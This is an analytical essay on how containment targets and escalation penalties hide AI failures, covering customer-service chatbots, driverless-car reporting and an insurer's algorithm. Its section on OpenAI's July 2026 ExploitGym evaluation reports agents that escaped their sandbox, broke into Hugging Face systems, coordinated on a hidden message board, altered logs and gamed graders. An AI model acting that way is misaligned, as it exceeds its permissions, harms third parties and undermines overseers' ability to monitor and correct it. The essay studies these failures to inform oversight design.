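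Contracts can also pay for escalation. Fin charges $0.99 when its software completes a "Procedure", a sequence of steps written by the client, that ends in a planned handoff to an employee. It earns the same amount for a resolved case, so the fee favours neither outcome. But if the client puts the same handoff instruction in its general escalation rules, Fin earns nothing for following it. Two clients who want the same cases to reach their staff can therefore give the vendor different incentives, depending on where they put the instruction.

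### Paying by the minute or by the conversation

The analytics company CallMiner argues in Call Centre Helper's *Why Containment Is the Wrong Metric in AI Voice Automation* that charging for software by usage, an older pricing method, encourages quick transfers. If a phone bot spends two minutes making no progress before it transfers a call, the buyer pays for those minutes and for the employee's time, so the buyer wants the bot to transfer sooner when it cannot help.

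Per-minute pricing gives the buyer a reason to keep calls short, but the vendor earns more the longer the bot talks, whether or not the customer ever reaches an employee. This pricing therefore discourages delay only if the buyer controls when the bot transfers a call. CallMiner also writes that vendors often record abandoned conversations as failures and aren't paid for them. Fin and Salesforce don't do this when a customer falls silent after an answer.

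A flat fee per conversation comes closest to neutral. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* lists one at $2, the same as its price for a resolution. The 1,000 conversations above would cost $2,000 at the flat fee. Paying by resolution would cost $1,400 if Salesforce's rule counted the same 700 resolutions as Fin's. The client would save $600, but the vendor would earn $2 from a conversation only if it counted as resolved. Salesforce also sells credits that work out at $0.10 for a standard action, such as looking up an order, so the vendor earns more when a conversation involves more actions.

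Some bills mix these methods. Intercom, Fin's wider customer-service platform, does not charge for its voice agent's work when a caller asks for a person, but it bills the phone call by the minute. Checking a contract therefore means adding up every charge that changes when a case goes to an employee.

### Dashboards

A containment rate penalises escalation only when something depends on it, such as a manager's bonus or a vendor's renewal. Surveys show how many companies track the rate but not how many attach consequences to it. In the Salesforce surveys that Calabrio relays, 56% of companies tracked case deflection in 2020 and 67% did in 2022. A company can hardly set a target for something it doesn't track, so 67% is roughly the upper limit on the share of surveyed companies that had a deflection target in 2022.

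Contact centres have seen a similar problem with average handle time, the length of a typical call. CallMiner says that when managers earned bonuses for short calls, employees rushed customers, cut off complicated calls and avoided escalations. It gives no data, but its account suggests looking for rewards tied to the metric.

The chatbot company Ada was criticising containment rates in 2023, and by September 2026 people who sell and study contact-centre software were describing a shift towards measuring resolution. *Conversation to Completion redefines contact center AI* (Nicole, 2026) quotes Ram Rajagopalan, a Zoom product head, as saying that many customers measured only containment a year or 18 months earlier and now talk about solving the whole problem. *Contact center AI shifts focus to resolution* (Knight, 2026) reports the same view from two industry analysts. Both articles cover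 the same event, which featured companies that sell these products, so they are stronger evidence of what vendors now promise than of what managers reward.

A system can also keep an old measure under a new name. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) sets out a new formula for the "automated resolution rate" on its dashboard. Until May 2026, the rate was the share of conversations that passed the language model's check. It now also includes "contained" conversations, which did not pass. If 500 of 1,000 conversations pass the check, 200 are contained, 250 go to employees and 50 are only small talk, the old formula gives 50% and the new one 70%, although the chatbot has not changed.

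Zendesk told clients that the rate might rise, and its dashboard shows the two groups separately. But it recalculates up to two years of past conversations under the new definitions, so a manager checking the trend would see no sudden jump. A team with a 60% target from the previous year would now meet it without solving any more cases. The invoice is a better guide than the headline rate because Zendesk still charges only for the 500 conversations that passed.

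The same question applies to the figures vendors advertise. Salesforce says that Agentforce, the product line that includes the Help Agent, has handled 4.3 million inquiries on the company's help site and resolved 70% of them, or about 3 million. It does not define "resolved" for that figure. If the billing rule applies, the 3 million include every inquiry in which the customer received an answer and let the session expire.

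### Routing rules and instructions

The rules for a transfer affect customers more directly than the price or the dashboard does. CallMiner's author describes trying to cancel a subscription that the author had already paid for. The chatbot's records showed the subscription ending the next month, although six months remained, and the chatbot acknowledged that this did not look right. It then repeated its explanation of how cancellation should work until the author demanded a transfer. The author suspects that the company was rewarding containment. That is possible, but the same loop would occur if the company had never written a rule for conflicting dates. Customers cannot tell which of these is the cause, and the company has to read the transfer conditions to find out.

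*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such conditions in a customer-service system already in use. A language model reads each message and signals when the customer may need a person. Fixed program code then decides whether escalation is appropriate, using the system's counts of earlier clarifying questions and requests for a person. A customer's request is therefore one input to the decision and does not guarantee a transfer.

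There are sensible reasons for this design. A rule that looked for the word "agent" would transfer a customer who writes that her travel agent made the booking. Fixed code is also more predictable than a language model's judgement. The system by Wu and colleagues uses it to limit how often the chatbot may ask for clarification, so their rules can send a case to an employee as well as hold it back. Such a limit could have ended the double-charged customer's loop.

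Whether the rules amount to a penalty depends on the numbers in them. Wu and colleagues leave these numbers to whoever runs the system and do not test different values. They also reset the counts when the customer changes subject, so that requests about one problem don't affect another. Suppose the system requires two requests for a person. A customer asks to speak to a person about a refund, gets an answer about delivery instead, follows that up, and asks again. If the software treats delivery as a new subject, it counts her second request as her first.

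A fixed number of requests also does not account for what is at stake. Under the threshold formula, a layer should escalate more readily when an error would do more harm, but a two-request rule makes a customer with a missing salary payment ask twice, the same as one asking about opening hours. A company can check its own logs for this effect by finding the conversations in which someone asked for a person and counting how many of those customers reached one.

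Some settings require customers to complete a task before they can reach an employee. *Fin AI Agent outcomes* (Sher) describes an option that collects information from customers before an employee joins. If a customer asks for a person but stops replying without giving the details, Fin still marks the conversation as resolved and charges for it. This differs from Fin's general rule that it never charges once a customer has explicitly asked for a person. The questions can save employees time, and most customers may answer them, but those who don't are recorded as successes even though they explicitly asked for help.

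The written instructions that a company gives its chatbot also need to be checked for penalties on escalation. An instruction to "try to solve the problem before offering a transfer" can have the effect of a penalty even though it contains no number. The strength of this effect depends on the model, so the company would have to run the same conversations with and without the instruction to measure it.

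### Training and test scores

A system can penalise escalation before anyone sets a price or writes a rule, if the developers' score gives too little credit for justified transfers. Suppose a test gives the layer one mark for a right answer and one mark for transferring a case it would have got wrong. To maximise its marks, the layer will answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. If a transfer takes $5 of staff time and an error costs $20, it should answer only above 75%, so equal marks have the same effect as a $5 escalation penalty. If the test gives nothing for any transfer, as some tests give nothing for "I don't know", the layer scores best by answering everything.

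The choice of test cases also matters. Wu and colleagues test part of their system on customer messages that reviewers have matched to the help article that answers them. The software gets a mark for picking that article and none for a transfer. This is mostly reasonable, since these messages have an answer. But the test includes no case in which a transfer was right, so a developer who chose between models on this score alone could see that a model transfers too often but never that it transfers too rarely.

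Wu and colleagues also use a set of 200 whole conversations in which reviewers marked where the software should answer, ask for clarification or transfer the conversation. A conversation passes only if every turn is right. Using pairs of better and worse choices to train the model that makes the final decision raised the pass rate from 86.5% to 90.5%. This test can detect a missed transfer, but it counts missed and needless transfers as equal failures, so the overall rate does not show which kind the training reduced.

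Corrections from staff can further bias the training against escalation. In the same system, when a conversation reaches an employee, a panel shows the articles that the software considered. The employee can mark the one that would have solved the problem, and the developers can use that choice for training. Every such correction comes from a conversation that the software handed over, and many will show how it could have answered instead. Employees cannot mark the opposite mistake, where the software answered wrongly instead of transferring the customer, unless the customer comes back. Wu and colleagues partly make up for this by having people and software review replayed conversations. A company that trained its chatbot only on employees' corrections would teach it to escalate less, even if the company had never set a target.

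## Deciding whether the customer-service case applies to another agent

An AI agent that drives a car or assesses an insurance claim also handles cases before any person does, but its mistakes come to light in different ways from a chatbot's. The argument against containment targets carries over to another agent to the extent that four conditions hold:

1. The layer decides what people see.
2. Someone scores the layer on that decision.
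3. The layer or its operators can respond to the score.
4. Wrong contained cases do not surface soon by another route, such as a complaint, a failed test or an accident.

A company can check the first condition by taking a case that the layer kept and got wrong, and tracing how a supervisor would find out about it. It can check the second by looking at the contract, dashboard, routing rules and training score. The third, which the four-step claim left implicit, holds if developers train the agent on the score, managers change settings to meet it, or the agent works out during a task how someone will score the result. The third condition rarely fails completely. Even when the agent is a recorded phone menu, which can't adapt to a target, the manager who decides which key leads to an employee can change the menu to meet one.

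The fourth condition is a matter of degree, and depends on how many errors surface and how long they take. An agent that makes the same mistake 20 times a day will have made it 20 times if the first report comes after one day, and 600 times if it comes after 30. Whether a report comes soon enough also depends on how quickly the harm becomes permanent, which might take minutes for a bank transfer and weeks for a magazine subscription.

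The conditions also help in choosing a remedy. If an agent meets all of them except the second, people may still be missing its failures, but dropping a target would change nothing. In the earlier example of 100,000 cases, the chatbot left 6,000 failures unescalated even when nobody penalised escalation.

### Customer service

A shop's chatbot meets the first condition if employees read only the conversations it transfers. It meets the second if a manager's bonus depends on containment, or if the vendor loses its fee whenever an employee takes over. Almost any chatbot in use meets the third condition, because the shop can rewrite the routing rules and the vendor can retrain the software.

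The fourth depends on customers getting in touch again. The double-charged customer can see the second charge on her bank statement, so she will probably phone. If the chatbot wrongly tells a customer that the refund deadline has passed, she has no reason to phone, because she believes it. Repeat contacts therefore reveal only the failures that customers notice.

A phone call can warn a company about its chatbot only if someone connects the call to the earlier chat. Suppose that 700 of the customers behind the chat channel's 8,400 contained conversations in a month phone within a week about the same problem. A company that keeps phone and chat records apart sees 700 ordinary calls and a containment rate of 70%, but if it matches the records by customer account, it learns that at least one in twelve contained chats led to a call. That share should rise if the chatbot gets worse at something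 customers notice, which the containment rate would not show. It is not a failure rate, because some callers will have a follow-up question and other customers will have given up without calling.

### OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Agents running on these models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the causes, including one related to escalation that it calls "difficult tasks without a safe exit". The agents rarely gave up on a task, even when it appeared impossible.

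The test, ExploitGym, contains 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Its creators say some tasks may be impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, the unsolved tasks made up only 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700.

OpenAI's grader checked whether the agent had the right answer. Like a test that gives no marks for a transfer, such a grader favours carrying on even when the chance of success is one in a thousand, as long as the attempt doesn't lower the score.

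The agents had already faced impossible tasks in training. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally made a spreadsheet task impossible by having it depend on internet files that the agent could not reach. The agent reasoned at length and then tried to get internet access. Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note asking other agents for it. A person who received that request could have supplied the file or withdrawn the task. In other training tasks, agents earned rewards for getting around restrictions, and OpenAI thinks this may have encouraged similar behaviour in July.

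In the unsolved tasks, the agents lacked an escalation route. Nobody scored them on how seldom they asked for help, so there was no containment target to remove. The obvious remedy is to give agents a way to stop or ask for help and to credit them for using it. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward agents for stopping safely or asking for clarification.

The lack of a safe exit cannot by itself explain the incident. OpenAI also names agents' attempts to cheat on tasks, unauthorised communication between agents, and agents adopting one another's goals. It had run the evaluation without its product safeguards. OpenAI later found that the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. The impossible tasks alone were therefore not enough to make the behaviour common.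 Some agents that found the message board declined to take part, so the pressure to continue did not affect every agent equally.

Many of the agents that kept attacking Hugging Face already had the correct answer to their task. They had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the extra days of work did not improve their scores. The agents were responding to a score they had inferred, so someone applying the third condition has to consider what an agent is likely to believe about its scoring as well as how the scoring works.

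The fourth condition held only in part, because warnings did reach people. An internal team saw an agent using the message board in late May. On 27 June responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The leaders who handled an outage on 5 July did not know how significant the messages between agents were. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, nearly ten weeks after the first note on the board. OpenAI had software that checks agents' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not switched it on for these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

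Some agents tried to conceal their methods by altering their outputs or message logs. OpenAI found that these attempts did not change the logs that its graders and monitors see, and found little evidence that agents were trying to mislead human reviewers. The evidence therefore remained available to people, who either did not read it or did not pass it to those who could stop the run.

### Driverless cars in California

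Since 2014 California has required companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to report *disengagements*, which occur when the human safety driver takes over because of a technical failure or another concern. Fewer takeovers per mile look like better software, much as fewer transfers to a person look like a better chatbot. The latest annual figures, published by the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), cover more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. The DMV states there that it did not design the reports for comparing companies.

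Other people used the reports for comparisons anyway. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, reported that the company Nuro averaged 646 miles per disengagement in 2025, down from 2,044 in 2024. Nuro's drivers therefore took over about three times as often per mile. Worse software could explain the increase, but so could harder roads or more cautious drivers.

Companies can also improve the number without improving the software. Insurance Journal's *Why Safety Numbers on Driverless Cars Don't Add Up* (2018) noted that the law gave companies considerable leeway over which takeovers to report. Kyle Vogt, then chief technology officer of the self-driving company Cruise, argued that the reporting rule led companies to test in easier places, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*. He also said drivers sometimes took over out of caution or as a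 courtesy to other road users.

The most worrying possibility is that a company tells its safety drivers to wait a little longer before taking over. A driver who intervenes at the first doubt adds a disengagement to the report, while one who lets the car continue may add nothing, so the reporting rule puts an escalation penalty on caution. The critics give reasons to expect companies to give this instruction, but do not show that any company has.

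Most of these critics worked for the companies the state was measuring, and a company with poor figures has a reason to attack the measure. Waymo's criticism is harder to dismiss, because Insurance Journal's article shows that Waymo had the fewest human interventions at the time. Waymo later said the metric gave no relevant insight into its technology, as quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road*, an article by the law firm Fenwick.

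The DMV has since dropped the measure. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced new rules on 28 April 2026, and California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The old reports included precautionary and routine takeovers. Under the new rules, a takeover counts only when the test driver is responding to a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably. Participants in the consultation had asked for this narrower measure to replace the old one, partly to avoid the burden of reporting routine takeovers.

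Careful drivers no longer make a company look worse, but someone still has to decide what counts as a malfunction. If a car with working sensors misjudges a cyclist's speed and the driver steps in, the company could decide that this was a malfunction or that it wasn't. The change may therefore remove some reports of real mistakes that a careful driver corrected in time.

Other reports required under the new rules depend less on the company's judgement. They cover collisions, driverless vehicles that stop and need human help, and police notices of traffic violations. During testing, companies also report hard braking. In the DMV's proposal, this meant slowing by at least 3 metres per second, at a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. The car's measurements can show hard braking whether or not a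 driver intervened.

Hard-braking reports still miss cases where a car should have braked but didn't, unless it hits something. Companies also stop filing these reports when testing ends. According to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), companies with deployment permits report collisions, immobilised vehicles, certain system failures and miles travelled, but not braking. Monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September, so it is too early to tell whether companies will find ways to manage the new numbers too.

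Whether the customer-service argument applies to cars depends on who oversees them. A safety driver watches the road and can take over without a request from the software, so the first condition doesn't hold for the driver. But a regulator relies mostly on the company's reports, and the company can respond to others' comparisons. The old rule therefore suffered from Goodhart's law even though the software did not control which moments the driver saw.

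A car without a safety driver is closer to the chatbot. It may ask a remote employee for help when it meets something it cannot handle, and that employee does not watch every mile. If a company scored its cars on how rarely they asked, the case would meet the first three conditions. Serious crashes would still come to light, since they involve other road users, police and hospitals. Waymo reports that its cars have 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers, based on more than 220 million miles without a driver. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) cautions that companies report inconsistently, so there is no common standard for judging such claims. Crash counts are also a poor measure of near misses, which happen more often and could give an earlier warning.

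### The UnitedHealth lawsuit

UnitedHealth is the largest seller of Medicare Advantage plans, which are private insurance plans that provide government-funded health benefits to older Americans. A lawsuit filed in 2023 accuses the company of using an algorithm called nH Predict to wrongly deny payment for rehabilitation and other care after a hospital stay. The algorithm predicts how long a patient will need that care.

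The allegations most relevant to oversight concern the insurer's employees. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news organisation STAT claimed, citing internal documents, that managers set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days. The complaint, which cites STAT, alleges that the company disciplined and fired employees who did not follow the projections, whether or not patients needed more care, as reported in Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. UnitedHealth has said that it uses the tool only as a guide.

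A 1% margin would leave employees very little room. If the goal applied to each patient, the margin on a projected 20-day stay would be less than five hours. If it applied to an employee's average, the margin for 50 such patients would be a total of ten days. One patient who needed two more weeks would exceed it, unless others went home early.

If the allegations are true, employees were penalized for disagreeing with the algorithm's projections, which is a different mechanism from the chatbot's. The employees handled patients' cases themselves, so the algorithm did not choose which cases a person saw. For managers further up, however, the result would be similar to a high containment rate. Stays would closely match the projections, which would make the algorithm look accurate, even though employees had a strong reason to make them match.

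Patients can appeal a denial, so some errors may surface anyway. How much warning this gives depends on how often patients appeal. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies 1,000 claims in a year and patients appeal 2% of them. It receives 20 appeals, and would receive 40 if wrong denials doubled. A manager who tracked successful appeals would be warned of the change, even though 98% of the wrongly denied patients would get no correction. If ill or isolated patients appeal less often than others, the warning would be weakest for the people at greatest risk.

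An appeal may also come too late to prevent the harm. The plaintiffs say they had to pay up to $70,000 themselves to continue care. Someone judging whether the fourth condition holds for an insurer should therefore ask what share of denials are appealed, what share of those appeals succeed and how long they take. If few patients appeal, a high success rate would not show that the other denials were wrong as often, since patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal.

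The suit against UnitedHealth was still pending in September 2026, and the court had not decided whether the allegations were true. In February 2025 the court dismissed several claims but let two continue, breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith and fair dealing (Becker's, *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*). On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents, granting the plaintiffs' requests at least in part in six of seven categories (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*).

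In May the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to disclose expert declarations in support of a class action (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). The plaintiffs also asked the court to reject a defence that UnitedHealth wanted to add more than a year after the deadline (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). The latest filing in the record is UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), from 4 September.

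The two remaining claims concern whether UnitedHealth kept its obligations to its members. A judgment could therefore settle the case without establishing whether a staff goal hid the algorithm's errors from managers. The documents that the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce may be more useful for answering that question than the judgment.

### Where the argument weakens

Automated tests often check every change a software-repair agent makes, whether or not the agent is confident. Suppose an escalation penalty leads such an agent to submit 50 faulty changes for tasks it would otherwise have passed to a programmer. If the tests catch 90% of faulty changes, they flag 45 and miss five. Without tests, all 50 could go unnoticed. The penalty still wastes time, but the overseers learn about most of the failures it causes from the tests.

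Whether the customer-service case applies to an agent graded by tests depends on what the tests check. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software package without access to the original. The agent found a way to reach the original and copied it into its submission. The grading accepted the copy and gave a high reward, so the result did not show that the agent had broken the terms of the task. Tests protect oversight only against the faults they can detect, and only if the agent cannot change or bypass the tests.

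The argument is also weaker when errors are cheap. In the threshold formula, a penalty costs the company the most on a single case when the layer keeps a case that it is certain to get wrong. The loss is then *c_w* − *c_l*, the cost of an error minus the cost of the person's time. If an escalation costs $5, that loss is $15 when an error costs $20, but only $1 when an error costs $6. If an error costs less than $5, escalating always costs more than it saves, so a containment target of 100% would do no harm even if every failure stayed hidden.

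The cost of an error here includes the customer's losses. An error can be expensive even if it is reversible in principle. An airline can restore a wrongly cancelled booking, but only if someone discovers the error before the seat is sold. The comparison also covers one case at a time, so it can miss the total cost of a repeated error. A $4 mistake on 50,000 accounts costs $200,000, and an employee who saw a few of those cases might have prevented the rest.

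Users who notice an error at once can make the fourth condition fail, and sometimes the first as well. For example, someone who reads every email an AI assistant drafts before sending it can correct mistakes without the assistant having to ask. But a user who has approved 200 good drafts may stop checking, and the assistant would then be deciding alone.

Users may also notice a failure without reporting it, as the Postal Service's callers who hung up in frustration did. The argument weakens only if users' reactions reach the people responsible for the system in a form they can recognise. A company can test this by counting how many known failures led to a complaint, a correction or a repeat request that someone linked to the original case.

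The table applies the four conditions to each case. The second condition is the easiest to change, since a company could turn a "no" into a "yes" by adding a target.

| Case | Layer decides what people see | Someone scores it on that | Layer or operators can respond | Wrong cases stay hidden | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service chatbot with a containment bonus | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if customers believe the answer or nobody links their call to the chat | Applies |
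| OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation | In part, because people did not read all the evidence | No | Yes | For weeks, despite early warnings | Does not apply directly, because the agents lacked a safe way to stop |
| Test car with a safety driver, under the old reporting rule | Not for the driver, but the company largely decides what the regulator sees | Yes, through outside comparisons | Yes | Near misses can, serious crashes rarely do | Applies to the regulator's view, not the driver's |
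| Car without a safety driver | Largely | Only if the company scores requests for help | Yes | Near misses can, serious crashes rarely do | Could apply if the company sets such a score |
| UnitedHealth, if the allegations are true | No, because employees handled the cases | The score was on departing from the projection | Yes | Depends on appeals | Applies in a changed form, as a penalty on disagreement |
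| Software agent with reliable tests | Only for faults that the tests miss | Depends on the company | Yes | Only faults that the tests miss | Applies weakly |
| Task where an error costs less than the person's time | Often | Depends on the company | Yes | Possibly | Does not apply, if the cost includes users' losses and repeated errors |
| Assistant whose user checks every result | No | Depends on the company | Yes | No | Does not apply while the user keeps checking |

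## Reading a falling escalation rate

A chatbot that meets all four conditions may still escalate less because its developers have improved it and it can now handle cases it once had to pass on. But a chatbot that holds back cases it should escalate produces the same fall in the monthly figures.

In the example with 100,000 cases, better accuracy and an escalation penalty can lower the escalation rate by the same amount. The layer at first escalated 15,000 cases. It had a 65% chance of getting each of 10,000 right and a 40% chance for each of the other 5,000. If a software update raises its accuracy on the 10,000 to 85%, above its 75% threshold, it rightly keeps them. The $3 escalation penalty also makes the layer keep them, but its accuracy on them is still 65%.

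| | Before | The layer improves | The layer gets a $3 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalations | 15,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Containment rate | 85% | 95% | 95% |
| Hidden failures, if no customer complains | 6,000 | 7,500 | 9,500 |
| Cost to the company | $195,000 | $175,000 | $215,000 |

Employees receive the same 5,000 cases in the last two columns, so a manager could read every case carefully and still not know which change had happened.

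In the example, hidden failures rise even when the layer improves, because employees would have got all 10,000 cases right and the layer gets 1,500 wrong. The company still gains, because it saves $50,000 in staff time and loses $30,000 to the extra errors. So a rise in hidden failures is not proof of a penalty either. The layer's accuracy on the cases it has newly started to keep distinguishes an improvement from a penalty.

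If we ignore needless escalations, the escalation rate is the share of cases that need a person multiplied by the share of those cases that the layer passes on. The improved layer passes on all of the 5% of cases that need a person, while the penalised layer passes on a third of the 15% that do. Both escalation rates are 5%, so we need evidence from outside the layer's escalations to tell the two apart.

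### Repeat contacts

Customers who got a wrong answer may come back. In *Your Deflection Rate Is Lying to You*, Clare, a marketing executive at the contact-centre software company UJET, suggests counting a problem as solved only if the customer does not return with it within seven days.

The overall rate of repeat contact may barely change, though. Suppose that half of the customers who get a wrong answer return within a week, and 5% of those who get a right answer return with a follow-up question. In the example, the repeat-contact rate for contained cases starts at 8.2% and rises to 8.6% if the layer improves or 9.5% under the penalty. A busy holiday season could easily hide that difference. Among the 10,000 newly kept cases alone, the rate is about 12% if the layer improves and 21% under the penalty. A company should therefore look at repeat contacts in the subjects where escalation has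 fallen most.

Counting repeat contacts within a week misses failures that customers never notice or report, as well as errors that take longer to show, such as a wrong setting that first affects next month's bill.

### Requests for a person

A company can also compare how many customers ask for a person with how many reach one. Suppose 1,200 customers ask in one month and 1,080 reach an employee, but the next month only 720 reach one. If 800 asked in the second month, the chatbot still transferred 90% of them, and fewer people felt the need to ask. If 1,200 asked, as before, it transferred only 60%.

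*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) gives the best evidence that customers' requests for a manager can fall for a good reason. The study covered 5,172 customer-support workers for a large business-software company. The company gave some of them an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3 that suggested replies during chats, which they could use, edit or ignore. Workers with the assistant solved 15% more problems per hour, and the share of their chats in which a customer asked for a manager fell by almost a quarter, from about 6% to roughly 4.5%.

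The data cover 3 million chats, including 1.2 million by the 1,636 employees who had the assistant. Training places were limited, so people on the same team got the assistant at different times, mostly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. This let the researchers compare changes in each employee's results with those of colleagues who did not have it yet. Managers chose who went first, so the main study was not randomised and the comparison could be biased, but the estimates for handling time stayed almost the same when the researchers used the date of each team's first adoption instead. The company had also run a randomised pilot with about 50 employees, half of whom got the assistant, but the researchers did not know who was in its control group.

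As requests fell, the share of chats that employees resolved rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82%, too little to distinguish from no change, and customer satisfaction stayed flat. Because the resolution rate barely changed, something else probably reduced the requests. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter on average. The developers had also trained the assistant to favour empathetic replies, and customers' messages became markedly more positive. A chatbot could learn the same reassuring manner without becoming more accurate, and customers would then ask for a person less often while getting just as many wrong answers.

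Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted requests for a more senior person because they had no data on actual escalations. The employees in their study were also people, who could judge whether a suggestion made sense. The study shows that better help can reduce such requests. This makes the benign reading plausible for chatbots, but the study did not test it on them.

The number of requests for a human becomes less informative once customers learn that asking doesn't work. A company that counts requests with the chatbot's own detector will also miss those the chatbot failed to recognise, such as the double-charged customer's, so it needs to search the conversations separately.

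### Cases that arrive late or in worse condition

A layer that holds cases back may only delay some of them. Clare writes that problems self-service fails to solve return through other channels, often with a more frustrated customer and at a higher cost, but he gives no data on how often this happens. Employees may notice the returning problems before they appear in any report.

Their impression that cases are getting harder is weak evidence by itself, because the queue gets harder in the same way whether or not the layer has improved. In the example, two-thirds of the cases in the original queue had a 65% chance of success, and after either change every case in the queue has a 40% chance.

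How long the same kind of case takes to escalate is more informative. If customers with a duplicate charge used to reach an employee after three messages and now need nine, the chatbot is probably keeping them longer than it should. For a software agent, the equivalent is how many files it changes before asking a question. But the average leaves out customers who quit before reaching an employee. And a chatbot that solves more problems by asking more questions will also take longer to hand over the ones it can't solve.

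### Comparing cases of equal difficulty

The escalation rate can also fall because the cases have changed. Suppose a company's chatbot gets 10,000 cases in a month, and 2,000 of them concern disputed bills. It escalates half of the disputes and 5% of the other cases, so the overall rate is 14%. If the company then prints clearer bills, the number of disputes may halve, and 1,000 simpler questions may take their place. The overall rate would then fall to 9.5%, although the chatbot treats each kind of case as before.

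Comparing rates separately for each kind of case removes this effect. The company has to sort the cases by something the layer does not produce, such as subject or the amount of money involved. If it sorts them by the layer's own confidence, many of an overconfident layer's mistakes will end up among the easy cases.

Even a careful comparison can't distinguish a better layer from one penalised for escalating, because both escalate fewer disputed bills. A company can tell them apart by keeping a few hundred past cases with known answers and making every version of the layer answer all of them, including those it would normally escalate. On 400 cases from the 65% group, the old version would get about 260 right, an improved version about 340, and a version that differs only by the penalty about 260 again.

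This test uses past conversations, so it cannot cover a product that the company launched last week or show how a customer would have answered a new question from the chatbot. The result also means little if developers train the layer on the same conversations.

### Planted cases

Another check is to send the layer invented cases that should reach a person, disguised as cases from real customers. In *The Difficulty of Being Good*, Soltes (2018) did something similar with integrity hotlines, which companies run so that people can report misconduct. He made four different inquiries about alleged misconduct to nearly 250 companies and found obstacles at one in five, such as a disconnected phone line or an email that bounced. Managers at a company with a disconnected hotline would have received no calls on it, and could easily have concluded that the company had few problems.

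Under the $3 penalty, the layer in the example still escalates cases where it has a 40% chance of success, so if the company plants only obvious cases like these, the layer will escalate all of them while holding back 10,000 others. Cases nearer the threshold would reveal the penalty's effect, but an improved layer would be right to keep those. A planted case that the layer keeps should therefore count as a miss only if the layer answers it wrongly or if the company always wants a person to decide such cases, for instance when a customer reports a threat.

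Planted cases cannot reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to include. An agent may also recognise a test and behave differently, much as the OpenAI agents in July 2026 acted on a guess about their grader.

### When people report fewer problems

Researchers have faced the same ambiguity when studying people. The number of errors staff on a hospital ward report, like the number of cases a chatbot escalates, depends on both how many problems occur and how many of them get passed on.

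Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, found higher recorded rates of medication errors in hospital units whose members rated their nurse manager better, though she had expected better-led units to make fewer errors. Trained investigators recorded errors in eight units of two teaching hospitals for six months, using patients' charts, daily visits and confidential staff reports. The rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days, and their correlation with the manager's coaching was 0.74. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and the more open units generally had higher recorded error rates.

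Edmondson concluded that staff in the open units were more willing to report errors. Errors known only from voluntary reports correlated with coaching at 0.79. The correlation was 0.31, and not statistically significant, for errors that investigators also found in patients' charts. Finding those errors depends less on staff speaking up. With only eight units, chance could account for much of the difference between the two correlations. Edmondson also states that she could not separate the errors staff made from the ones that were detected, so her data do not show that the open units were safer.

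Later research has not settled that question. *Psychological safety and patient safety* (Montgomery and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nine studies of whether patients are safer where staff feel able to speak up. Five found a significant relationship, but the reviewers thought all five findings needed qualification.

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly 2 million internal reports from the hotlines of more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies with more reports later had fewer government fines and major lawsuits, and paid smaller amounts. This suggests that a high number of reports is more likely to mean that managers find out about problems in time to act than that the company has more problems.

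*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives the size of the effect for an earlier version of the study. The study compared companies one standard deviation apart in how actively they used their hotlines, roughly the gap between an average company and one in the top sixth. Over the next three years, the more active company had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements. The study found no evidence that the more active company was reported to outside regulators more often.

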